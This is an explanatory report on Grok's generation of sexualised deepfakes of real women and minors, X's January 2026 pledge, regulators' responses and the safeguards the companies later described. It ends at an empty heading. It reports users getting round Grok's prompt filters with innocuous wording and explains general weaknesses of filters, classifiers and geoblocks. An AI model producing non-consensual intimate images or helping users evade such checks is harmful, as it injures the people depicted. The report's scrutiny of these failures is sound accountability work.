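# xAI's pledge to curb sexualised deepfakes on Grok, and what came of it

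## How Grok makes and publishes images, and how the crisis began

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions, writes text and code, and makes images and videos. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, released Grok that November and built it into X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, which Musk also controls. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs, often women and girls, and Grok's account on X posted the results publicly. Outside estimates put the number of these images in the millions. On 14 January 2026, X's Safety account announced restrictions on Grok's images of real people (the January pledge). In June 2026, the magazine WIRED reviewed public links to Grok's output and found sexualised images of famous women still on Grok's website (the June investigation).

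A *sexualised deepfake* is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows a real, identifiable person undressed or in a sexual situation. A common way to make one is *nudification*, which means using software to edit a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed or in revealing clothing. Regulators often speak of non-consensual intimate imagery, or *NCII*, which covers sexual or nude images of a person, real or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material, or *CSAM*, is illegal when it is photographic and, in many countries, also when it is AI-generated. These categories overlap, but an image can fit one and not another. Much of what Grok produced that winter showed people in bikinis. Editing a photo to put a clothed woman in a bikini is nudification, but a court might not call the result intimate imagery.

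404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) traces the argument over AI-made nudes of real people back to 2017. Before Grok, a person who wanted such a picture generally had to find a specialist app or site to make it and then find somewhere to post it, whereas X provided both the tool and the audience.

### Three ways of reaching Grok

Users can reach Grok in three ways, and two companies run them. The plainest description is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026, "the Canadian findings"), which reports an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

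| Way in | Who runs it | Who sees the output | Image tools since |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | xAI | Anyone who can see the thread | March 2025; editing about a month later |
| Grok on X | X Corp. | Only the user, unless the user shares a link | August 2024 |
| Standalone Grok (app and Grok.com) | xAI | Only the user, unless the user shares a link | December 2024 |

xAI told the Commissioner that the @Grok account "is like any other user account on X" in many ways. When a user replies to a post, tags the account and types a request, it answers publicly in the same thread. So if someone asked it to alter a photo that a woman had posted of herself, the altered version appeared under her post, in front of the same audience. Grok on X is a chat window inside the network's app and site. People can use standalone Grok without visiting X, although they can sign in with an X account, and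 it has settings and features that the versions inside X lack.

Outsiders can collect and count what the @Grok account posts, but for the other two they must rely on their own tests and whatever links users choose to share. A fall in the number of public images therefore does not show how many are being made privately. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a consumer-protection suit against X Corp., xAI and SpaceX in March, cites a WIRED finding from early January that the standalone app and website produced material far more explicit than what appeared on X.

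Some sources describe Grok imprecisely, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Baltimore's lawyers describe two channels, X and the standalone app, and treat the chat window and the tagged account as a single "@Grok chatbot". Ofcom, the British media regulator, referred in January to "a feature on Grok on X", though the public images that had caused the alarm came mainly from the @Grok account. The distinction matters because a company can truthfully report that it has blocked something on the account while the chat window still allows it.

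### Who owns Grok and X

X Corp. runs the social network and xAI develops Grok. On 28 March 2025 the two came under a common owner, X.AI Holdings Corp., and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada calls them "sister" subsidiaries of that company. Baltimore, citing a news report of Musk's announcement, says instead that xAI bought X Corp. for about $33 billion in stock and that X Corp. became its subsidiary. The Commissioner's account is safer to follow because the Commissioner had written submissions from both companies and sets out the holding companies one by one. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the direct parent of X.AI Holdings, but the structure below X.AI Holdings did not change.

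xAI has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk announced another new name, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When Oregon sued in November, its attorney general named SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC alongside X Corp. and SpaceX, as Silverman noted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). The company was still xAI at the time of the January pledge and of the June investigation.

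The pledge itself came from an X account, though xAI operates two of the three ways of reaching Grok.

### The image tools up to the summer of 2025

Grok on X could not make pictures until August 2024, when X added an image generator that used Flux, a model from an outside firm, Black Forest Labs. The generator had few limits, and Fortune (2024) judged from the pictures in circulation that this was central to its appeal. Users were already making sexualised images of real people with it, including one of Kamala Harris, then vice president, as a dominatrix.

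xAI replaced Flux in December 2024 with a model of its own, Aurora. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes a network that builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each new piece from the text and image pieces that came before it. The company had trained it on billions of examples from the internet and advertised its skill at photorealistic portraits. Because Aurora could take a picture as input as well as text, it could also edit photographs, and xAI said that users on X would get this ability "soon". They got it the following spring. In March 2025 the @Grok account began making images from text requests, and about a month later users could tell it to edit existing ones.

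The basic features behind the crisis were in place by about April 2025. Users could ask the Grok account in a public thread to edit an image, and it would publish the result there.

Grok Imagine replaced Aurora that summer as the model behind all three ways of reaching Grok. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the new model was better at keeping the face from the original photo intact in the edited version. This is useful for ordinary retouching, but it later added to the danger of sexualised deepfakes because it makes their subjects recognisable.

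Sources differ on when xAI released Grok Imagine. The Commissioner dates the change of model to July. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter from fifteen American advocacy groups to state and federal authorities, gives 4 August as the release date and 7 August as the day xAI made the tool free to everyone. The dates may mark different stages, since paying users had access before the public did.

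### "Spicy" mode and the line between real and invented people

Grok Imagine could turn a still picture into a short video in one of four styles, including one called "Spicy". An xAI employee wrote in a since-deleted post that this mode "can do nudity". Sexual content was therefore a feature of the product, so any rule against sexualised deepfakes had to distinguish real people from invented ones.

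xAI did draw such a line. Its Acceptable Use Policy forbids sexualising children and "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". In January 2026, as California opened an investigation, Musk put the permissive half of the rule in plainer terms. According to SC Media's *California probes xAI over Grok’s explicit deepfakes*, which drew on CNBC's reporting, Musk wrote that Grok would allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films, the American category that admits under-17s only with an adult. Musk called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with each country's law.

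A topless image from Grok does not by itself show that xAI broke its promise, because the woman in it may not be real. Before the January pledge, xAI's wording also left it unclear whether bikini images were allowed, since few people would call a picture of someone in a bikini pornographic. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that xAI's and X Corp.'s terms did not seem to forbid sexualised deepfakes of people who had consented to being depicted that way, yet neither company had any process for checking consent.

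The line between real and invented people was also easy to cross in practice. When the advocacy groups tested Grok Imagine on 11 August 2025, they found that xAI did not offer the "Spicy" option for uploaded photos of real people. It did offer it for pictures Grok had generated, which can look exactly like a particular person. Six days earlier, the tool had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on the first attempt by Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at *The Verge*, who had not asked for nudity. Blocking uploads does not prevent this, because the model has learned the famous face from its training data and needs no uploaded photo.

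That mattered mainly for celebrities. An image model is much less likely to reproduce a private individual's face from a name, so the ban on uploaded photos was the main protection for private individuals, and the groups thought it was weak. In their letter, the Consumer Federation of America and its co-signatories called it "a small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any moment, and predicted "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" if it did. The torrent came four months later, mostly as still images from the @Grok account rather than as "Spicy" videos.

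### The "Edit Image" button and the last week of December

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' pictures. Clicking it took the user to Grok.com, where Grok Imagine made the edit. The user could then download the result or post it on X. The person who had posted the original had no say in the edit and might never learn of it.

This button probably made more people aware that Grok could alter a stranger's photo, but it cannot be the whole explanation for what followed. Many accounts treat it as the cause, and Baltimore's lawyers call it "a key driver" of the spread of NCII. The timing fits, but edits made with the button happened on standalone Grok and stayed private until the user chose to publish them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the concerns arose mainly from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photos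 since the spring. There are also signs of trouble before the button existed. Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, a running timeline for the website Futurism, cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day that places the first growth in successful undressing requests between 20 and 22 December.

Baltimore's lawyers put the start even earlier, alleging that output of NCII rose when Grok Imagine became free in August and "exploded" after xAI released a new version, Grok 4.1, in mid-November. They offer little to support the November date, and most other accounts place the surge at the end of December. xAI and X Corp. told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had found wording that got past the safeguards. Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, wrote more cautiously that Grok "apparently began granting"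 large numbers of requests to change other people's pictures. Neither account explains why a tool that had been public for months became so much more compliant within a few days, if it did. Grok may have been almost as permissive all along, and few people had tried.

Between 28 and 31 December the requests became a craze. Users typically asked for a bikini first and then pushed further. Grok's replies appeared in the thread, so other people could see which requests had worked and copy them. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes people increasingly using Grok to alter pictures that others had posted of themselves. The targets included celebrities and many women who were not public figures. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that someone had used Grok to undress her in a photo taken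 when she was 14. Musk joined in on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

### How governments reacted

Officials in several countries responded within days. On 2 January 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office widened an existing investigation of X to cover sexually explicit deepfakes, and India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content and report on its actions. The next day, Malaysia's communications regulator announced that it was investigating individual X users as well as harms on the platform. On 5 January European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Ofcom contacted both X and xAI that day and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In Poland, the speaker of parliament cited the affair in arguing for a pending digital safety law. In Brazil, Erika Hilton, a member of Congress, asked prosecutors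 and the data protection authority to act.

Indonesia and Malaysia went furthest, blocking Grok altogether, according to AFP's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. His announcement cited "spicy mode", according to The Record's *California AG to probe Musk’s Grok for nonconsensual deepfakes*. X published its pledge the same day. On 15 January, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI.

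## What xAI and X promised between December 2025 and May 2026

The first apparent promise came from the chatbot. Around New Year, the @Grok account posted a short letter expressing regret over "an incident on Dec 28, 2025", when Grok had made and shared an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. It attributed this to "a failure in safeguards" and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues." Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and others ran headlines saying that Grok had apologised.

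Grok wrote the apology, not anyone at xAI. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* pointed out that an X user had told the account to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". When someone else asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote one in the same layout, calling the image "just pixels" and saying that anyone who disliked it could log off. Both notes were responses to users' prompts, so there is no good reason to treat the first as xAI's position and ignore the second.

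A language model writes text that fits the request. Corporate apologies usually mention a review, so a model asked to apologise will tend to mention one, whether or not a review is under way. Nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's internal plans, and it had no authority to commit the company to anything. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), which cover standalone Grok, warn that output may be incorrect and may not represent the company's views. Those terms do not govern Grok on X, but the same caution applies there.

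Grok's replies are unreliable evidence, since others it posted that week contradicted each other. On 1 January, according to The Daily Beast, the account replied to a user that there had been "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing and that improvements were under way to block such requests entirely. A day later it replied to another user that it did not generate any images of children in bikinis.

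The letter's statement about a review may still have been true. X Corp. and xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had started investigating on 28 December. But the evidence for that is the companies' own account, and nobody reading the letter at the time could have known whether to believe the statement.

The letter's date is also uncertain. The Commissioner gives it as 28 December, apparently by mistake, since that is the date of the image. The Daily Beast gives it as Wednesday 31 December. The copy embedded in IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) is dated 1 January, although the article's text says 28 December. Time zones could explain the difference between 31 December and 1 January. If either of those dates is right, the letter came three or four days after the image, and only because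 a user asked for it.

xAI itself was still silent on 2 January, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026). Reporters who wrote to the company got the reply "Legacy Media Lies", as CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* recorded. The Daily Beast received the same words as an automatic response from the media team, while the safety team's automatic reply referred it to a child safety team that did not immediately answer.

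xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, is hard to read as a promise about sexualised deepfakes. It describes the company as monitoring the public's use of Grok on X and "rapidly responding" to risks. X users were asking Grok for bikini edits in huge numbers that day. But the passage concerns the kinds of risk that the framework covers, and the framework's section on malicious use is about serious injury, national security and weapons of mass destruction.

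### Blaming users, then charging them

X's Safety account made the first real company statement on Saturday 3 January. It said X acts against illegal content, including CSAM, by removing it, permanently suspending accounts, and working with governments and police "as necessary". It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The statement announced no fixes to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026).

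The statement covered only already illegal content on X's own network and what X would do to users after the fact. It did not say that Grok would refuse any requests. Most of the pictures then alarming people showed adult women in bikinis or underwear, and in many places it was unclear whether those were illegal. So a woman whose photo Grok had altered in that way could not tell from the statement whether X would remove the result.

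The public again learned of the next change from the chatbot. Fox News described a reply in which Grok told a user that its image tools were now for paying subscribers and explained how to sign up. This time there was a real restriction, which The New York Times (2026) dates to 8 January, but it was much smaller than the reply implied. TechSpot (2026) reported that it stopped free users only when they made requests by publicly replying to the @Grok account. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the app, and standalone Grok had not changed.

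On 14 January, hours before the pledge, Musk wrote that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok and added, "Literally zero." The New Year letter had been about girls in sexualised clothing, and such images could exist without making his statement false, because it covered only naked ones. The same day he invited users to try to break Grok's image moderation and reply with the results.

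### The January pledge, clause by clause

X's Safety account posted the January pledge on the evening of Wednesday the 14th. Some press reports attributed it to X and others to xAI. Much of the confusion that followed came from reading its clauses as one general ban, but they differ in which ways of accessing Grok they cover, what they block and where they apply.

| Promise | Where it applies | Act | Countries |
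|---|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | @Grok account | Editing | No limit stated |
| Image tools for paying subscribers only | @Grok account | Generating and editing | No limit stated |
| Geoblock on images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire | @Grok account and Grok on X | Generating; editing unclear | Only where such images are illegal |
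| Removal of CSAM and non-consensual nudity; reports to police | Posts on X | Hosting | No limit stated |

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X as writing that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from allowing edits of "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers. This was the strongest part of the pledge because it concerned what the tool would do, X described it as already done, and it covered not only nudity but also the bikini pictures that made up much of the December craze. The phrasing is clumsy and could mean edits to photos in which someone is already wearing a bikini, but everyone seems to have understood it as a ban on putting people into one.

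Reports disagreed about where the editing ban applied. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that Grok would not make such edits "in places where that is illegal", and SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) described the same limit. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the editing ban applied everywhere and that only the generation of new images depended on local law. That reading fits the pledge's wording better, because the phrase about illegality is in the sentence on geoblocking and the sentence on editing has no such condition.

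Other reports described the ban as broader than it was. The New York Times reported that X would no longer let anyone prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing". This wording omits "editing", so it also covers pictures made from a text description alone. Sherwood News did the same. Huo (2026), in *Elon Musk's X to block AI chatbot Grok from making explicit images*, was more careful about how users reached Grok, telling NPR's listeners that X would bar people from tagging it to make public images of real people. But Huo called those images "sexually explicit", which a bikini picture may not be.

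Anyone who wanted to create or edit images through the @Grok account now had to subscribe, which largely repeated the restriction of 8 January. X said this was to ensure that people who abuse the account to break the law or X's policies "can be held accountable", according to the Associated Press. A payment record may help police identify someone, and it may deter some people. But a subscription requirement does not block any particular image, and X's stated reason implies that some subscribers would still misuse the tool.

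**Geoblocking.** X also said that it now blocked all users in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal" from generating images of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire". The geoblock, which depends on the user's location, covered both the @Grok account and Grok on X, so it was the only clause on making images that applied to the private chat window within X.

X did not list the countries in the pledge. TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one and reports that X was complying with a law there against creating non-consensual deepfake images. Elsewhere the scope depended on how X's lawyers read local law. This is a serious weakness, because laws on intimate images tend to depend on consent or on how much of the body is visible, and few deal specifically with bikinis. The clause also did not protect people from abusers in other countries. A user in a country without such a law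 could still have Grok generate a picture of a British woman, despite the UK ban.

The editing and geoblocking clauses together left odd gaps. If a subscriber lived in a country where these images were legal, the @Grok account was supposed to refuse to edit a classmate's photo into a bikini picture, but the pledge did not stop it from generating a new picture of a film star in a bikini from her name. The pledge did not clearly stop even the edit in the chat window of Grok on X. In a country where the images were illegal, the chat window was supposed to refuse to generate them, but it was unclear whether "generate" included editing an uploaded photo. For private individuals, the rule on editing mattered more than the rule on generating new pictures, because a model can seldom produce their likeness without a photo.

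X said it was taking steps to remove CSAM and nudity, deal with users who broke its rules, and report people seeking such material to law enforcement, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* specifies that X was referring to posts and to non-consensual nudity. Much of this repeated the statement of 3 January, but X now named non-consensual nudity of adults alongside CSAM instead of leaving it under the general heading of illegal content.

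### What the pledge left out

The biggest omission was standalone Grok. The editing and geoblocking clauses named the Grok account and "Grok in X", and Sherwood News noted that the post did not say what the changes meant for the separate app, then fifth among free apps in Apple's App Store. The omission was serious because WIRED had found the most explicit material on standalone Grok. It was also odd, because xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had extended its blocks on sexualised deepfakes to standalone Grok on the day of the post. If so, the company had done more than X announced, but the public had no promise about standalone Grok to hold it to.

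X also did not make clear what would happen to the pictures that Grok had already made. It promised to remove non-consensual nudity from its network, but pictures of women in bikinis are not nudity. On a plain reading, the @Grok account would stop making these edits, but X would leave up a great many that the account had made in the previous three weeks. The pledge did not mention files on Grok.com either.

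xAI's closest thing to a public commitment on that hosted material is an undated help page, *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*. It tells people how to report an intimate image of themselves, or of someone they are authorised to represent, through the Grok Imagine dashboard or the image's public link. They do not need an account. xAI promises to remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of a valid request, and to tell the person the outcome. The promise is firm, but it depends on the victim finding the image, and she may never learn that it exists.

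The clauses on making pictures also applied only to real people. Soon after the post appeared, a subscriber replied asking Grok to put the post itself in a bikini, and Grok produced a picture of a woman in one. According to Sherwood News, she did not appear to be a real person. If so, the picture was within the rules. X did not explain how Grok would tell a real person from an invented one, or whether "images" included the videos that Grok Imagine could make.

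### The rules for users of Grok

Since 2 January 2025, before these announcements, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has forbidden violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, making pornographic likenesses of people and sexualising children. xAI could therefore say truthfully throughout the crisis that its rules prohibited pornographic deepfakes. But the policy is addressed to users. They must comply with the law, with pornographic likenesses listed as one example of what not to make, and xAI may suspend or close the accounts of those who disobey. The company's only undertaking, in a single sentence at the end, is that it reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

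The minimum-age clause in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April, warns parents that if users choose certain features or type suggestive language, Grok may respond with "some dialogue" involving coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, which summarises the June investigation, contrasts xAI's ban with this wording, saying the latest terms "explicitly state" that the system may generate "sexual situations". However, the clause is about conversation and does not give anyone permission to make sexual pictures of real people.

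The warning was already in the terms of June 2025, six months before the crisis, and the same sentence was still in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which the renamed company last updated on 27 October. The "Spicy" mode and Musk's defence of nudity for "imaginary" adults are better evidence of xAI's permissive approach to pictures.

Both the 2025 and the April 2026 versions of xAI's terms make users responsible for what they put into Grok and what comes out, and have them guarantee that they hold all the rights and permissions they need. The April version adds that users "accept liability" for that content. On paper, xAI deals with consent by relying on the guarantee of the person who uploads a photo. The woman in the photo, who may never have used Grok, is not a party to the agreement. People who use Grok inside X agree to X's terms instead.

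xAI's rules did eventually name the problem. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". That is far clearer than a ban on pornographic likenesses, and it settles most of the argument about bikini edits, at least when the person has not agreed. It may still leave room for consensual images, because the ban appears as an example of using the service in a way that violates someone's privacy or right of publicity.

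It is unclear when xAI added those words. They are not in the January 2025 policy. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records a revision on 11 May 2026 that contained a ban on animal cruelty. That ban is also in the August text but not in the 2025 one, so xAI had made some of the changes by May. The entry does not show whether the nudification ban was among them.

### From February to May

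After January, the companies' statements became more general. For Safer Internet Day in February, X declared "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation", including AI-generated content, and said it enforced strict policies to keep minors safe. AIChief's account of the statement, taken from a report in *The Verge*, doesn't mention adults, although adult women were the main targets of the winter's images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reported that X returned to child protection at greater length in November, after Oregon and Virginia had sued.

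xAI was more specific when it answered a class action that plaintiffs brought in California in March. By IBTimes UK's account, the company maintained that it had put new safeguards in place to block the generation of explicit, non-consensual deepfakes, and repeated that it strictly prohibited CSAM. If that paraphrase is accurate, xAI was making a claim about what Grok would do, and without the January pledge's limits to particular ways in or particular countries. It was also narrower in one respect, since "explicit" leaves out many of the bikini pictures that X had specifically named.

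In April, after NBC News reported that such images were still appearing, X's safety team said that it bars users from making explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, and from "using our tools to undress real people". This is the broadest of X's statements, because it is not limited to the @Grok account or to countries with a law against such images, and "undress" is broad enough to cover a bikini edit. But it only sets out what users may not do, whereas in January X said it had taken technical measures to stop the account from allowing certain edits.

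In a disclosure in May, SpaceX, by then the parent of both companies, warned investors that Grok's more permissive modes carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Companies routinely list possible risks in such documents, so the warning is not an admission that the safeguards were failing. But it was franker than the public statement, which could easily leave readers thinking the matter was closed.

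X's January and April promises differ in who is at fault when another image appears. If a man uses Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph, he has broken the rule that X restated in April, and X can cite that rule as proof that it never allowed such images. If he made the image by tagging the @Grok account, the measures that X announced in January have also failed, and the companies are responsible for that failure. Reporters could test the January claim with an account and a photograph. To find out whether X enforces its April rule, they would need X's records of how many offenders it catches and what it does to them.

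## The changes the companies say they made

xAI and X Corp. gave their fullest account of what they changed to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in the first half of 2026. Their lawyers gave a shorter one that March in the Netherlands, where Offlimits, a non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, had sued to stop Grok from undressing people. The judge quoted it in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). X also answered questions from Ofcom by 9 January, but Ofcom's reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) explains that the law bars the regulator from publishing what X wrote. The two public accounts agree on the main events and differ on several dates.

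### The safeguards before the crisis

xAI told the Commissioner that even before December it had filters on both prompts and outputs, moderated content, and checked images against lists of known CSAM. X Corp. pointed to its policies, its reporting system and its procedure for reviewing and removing posts.

A prompt filter checks the request before Grok makes anything. The simplest kind looks for listed words, and the Commissioner gives "child" as an example from xAI's system. Such a filter takes little computing power and stops the image from being made, but it only works if users choose the expected words. The companies say users got past it in December with innocent-looking ones. Requests to edit photos are harder to filter because the important facts are in the photo. A request to change what "she" is wearing does not show how old she is or whether she agreed.

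An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user receives it, so the wording of the request matters less. It can estimate how much of a body is visible and whether the person looks like a child, but not whether the person consented. xAI's classifier also has to distinguish real people from invented ones, because the company permits nudity of invented adults. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk* reports that Musk restated this policy in March 2026. A ban on all nudity would require a much simpler classifier.

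Every classifier also makes mistakes, and making it stricter blocks more forbidden pictures but also refuses more harmless ones, such as swimwear advertisements and holiday photos. At Grok's scale, even a small error rate matters. If users made a million forbidden requests, a filter that caught 99% of them would still let through 10,000. Amazon's system shows how common false alarms can be. Its AI division sent about 1.1 million reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in 2025, and human reviewers later judged 99.6% of them to be false alarms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon was scanning material from the public web, so its rate is a poor guide to Grok's.

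Hash matching is more dependable but much narrower. Software reduces a known abuse image to a short code and compares each new file's code with a list of such codes. xAI used NCMEC's list, among others. This can catch a user who uploads a known abuse image for Grok to alter. It can't recognise a new picture that Grok has generated, because that picture isn't on any list, and a CSAM list doesn't protect an adult woman whose holiday photo someone has edited.

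The companies also counted their privacy impact assessments as safeguards. These are internal reviews meant to identify a product's privacy risks before they cause harm. X Corp.'s assessment covered Aurora, the older image model, and the company did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026. In the updated version, the company claimed that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", a conclusion the Commissioner rejected.

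xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account was only another route to functions that already existed. That overlooked the main danger of the account, which was that it published whatever it made. xAI's assessment did foresee that someone might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. One of its protections was a limit on how much people could do without logging in, so that xAI could trace misuse to an account and shut it. The company seems to have had in mind a few bad actors who would rather not be traced. The users who caused the crisis were logged in to X and made their requests in public threads.

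### The changes, date by date

| Date | Change | What it covered | Where the companies reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | Crisis protocol; "sweeps" for content that broke the rules, repeated in early January | Existing posts, images and prompts | Canada |
| About 4 January 2026 | Stronger filters against sexualised images of minors | Grok on X and Grok.com | Netherlands |
| 8 January | Block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people; image tools for subscribers only | @Grok account | Canada |
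| 14 January | The same block, for all users | Grok on X and standalone Grok | Canada |
| 16 and 22 January | Stricter guidelines for X's Safety team | Moderation of posts on X | Canada |
| "At least 20 January" | Limits on showing real people in revealing attire | All three ways in, worldwide | Netherlands |
| Undated, reported by June | Better rejection of requests to remove or alter clothing; better detection of minors; new limits on free users; checks of social media | Mainly standalone Grok | Canada |
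| Still in development in June | Filter that takes account of context | xAI's tools | Canada |

X Corp. said it began its crisis protocol on 28 December, shortly after it learned of the public complaints. For eleven days, the companies relied mostly on sweeps, in which staff or software search existing material for violations. They said they acted against both the content and the users responsible. Sweeps can remove pictures that a filter missed, but they don't stop Grok from making more.

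The Commissioner considered this too slow. The Dutch account is slightly more favourable to the companies, because it dates the first new filters to about 4 January, a week after they knew, although those filters concerned only minors. Harrison Dupré quotes a statement from November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia had sued, in which X said "we acted promptly to tighten its protections". Although a week or two may be quick for rebuilding a filter, xAI could have switched off image editing on the @Grok account while it worked, and neither the Commissioner's account nor the Dutch one suggests that it did.

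The entry for 8 January is hard to reconcile with other evidence. xAI said that from that day it prevented the @Grok account from answering prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes, including attempts to get round the filters. But according to Dupré's timeline, paying users could still have Grok undress people on 9 January, and X did not announce its ban on such edits until the 14th. Perhaps the first block covered nudity and xAI added bikinis later, or perhaps the block did not work well. The Commissioner's report does not explain what xAI counted as "sexualised".

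xAI's claim that it extended the block to the standalone Grok app on 14 January is similarly in doubt. Apple, which reviews every update to an iPhone app, found the app still inadequate at some point that month. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter from Apple to three US senators, obtained by NBC News, about updates meant to fix the problem. Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* quotes Apple's judgement that X had "substantially resolved its violations" while the Grok app "remained out of compliance". Apple threatened to remove the Grok app and approved a later version. The rejected version may have predated the block of 14 January. Even so, Apple's findings are useful because it reviewed the two apps separately and found that the fix to Grok lagged behind the fix to X.

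The companies' Dutch lawyers gave yet another date, writing to Offlimits on 6 March that limits on showing real people in revealing attire had been in force worldwide "as of at least 20 January". That wording could include the 14th, but in court they said xAI had strengthened its safeguards on the 20th, which suggests a new change that day. The judge at the Amsterdam District Court also wondered why the measures apparently covered Grok.com but not the standalone app. The Canadian report treats the app and website together and does not mention any such gap.

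X's geoblock appears in neither list. A geoblock estimates a user's country from their internet address and applies that country's rule, so users can get around it with software that routes their connection through another country. It lets a company obey one country's law while still offering the feature elsewhere. If the other blocks applied worldwide, as the lawyers said, the geoblock would have added little.

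The record is least informative about the staffing changes. X Corp. told the Commissioner that it had updated its Safety team's training, revised its internal policies and issued the two sets of stricter guidelines, but did not describe their contents. These changes concern what moderators do about users and posts on X, so they would not have made Grok refuse more requests.

### What the later measures suggest about the first ones

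After the Commissioner sent them preliminary findings, the companies described further changes. xAI said it had improved its ability to recognise and refuse requests to remove or alter clothing. Such requests are the central case of nudification, and xAI had already said in January that it was blocking them, so the January filters must have been imperfect. xAI also said it had updated its real-time monitoring and was searching social media beyond its own site for Grok images that broke its rules.

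The filter still in development would take into account the context of a user's prompts. xAI did not publicly explain the design, but context matters because users in December often reached an explicit image in steps. A filter that checks each message separately may allow every step, whereas one that checks the whole exchange, and perhaps the original photo, is more likely to detect that the requests are leading to an explicit image.

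In court, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not pay penalties for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). But its lawyers had just written that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted the creation of NCII or CSAM. The judge found it inconsistent to call CSAM impossible while arguing that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance. The judge countered the denial about NCII with a video that Offlimits had made with Grok on 9 March, which showed a real person in a sexualised context.

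The companies' lawyers reported one test, in which Grok on X refused the prompts that Offlimits used that day. This is some evidence that the filter in the chat window worked by then, but weak evidence about the rest of Grok, because a prompt that fails in the chat window may succeed in the app. The test also does not show what Grok would have done before the complaint. The companies had not tested prompts that specified a child's age because, they said, doing so is illegal. The Amsterdam District Court noted that they were nonetheless certain Grok could not make CSAM.

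### The paywall

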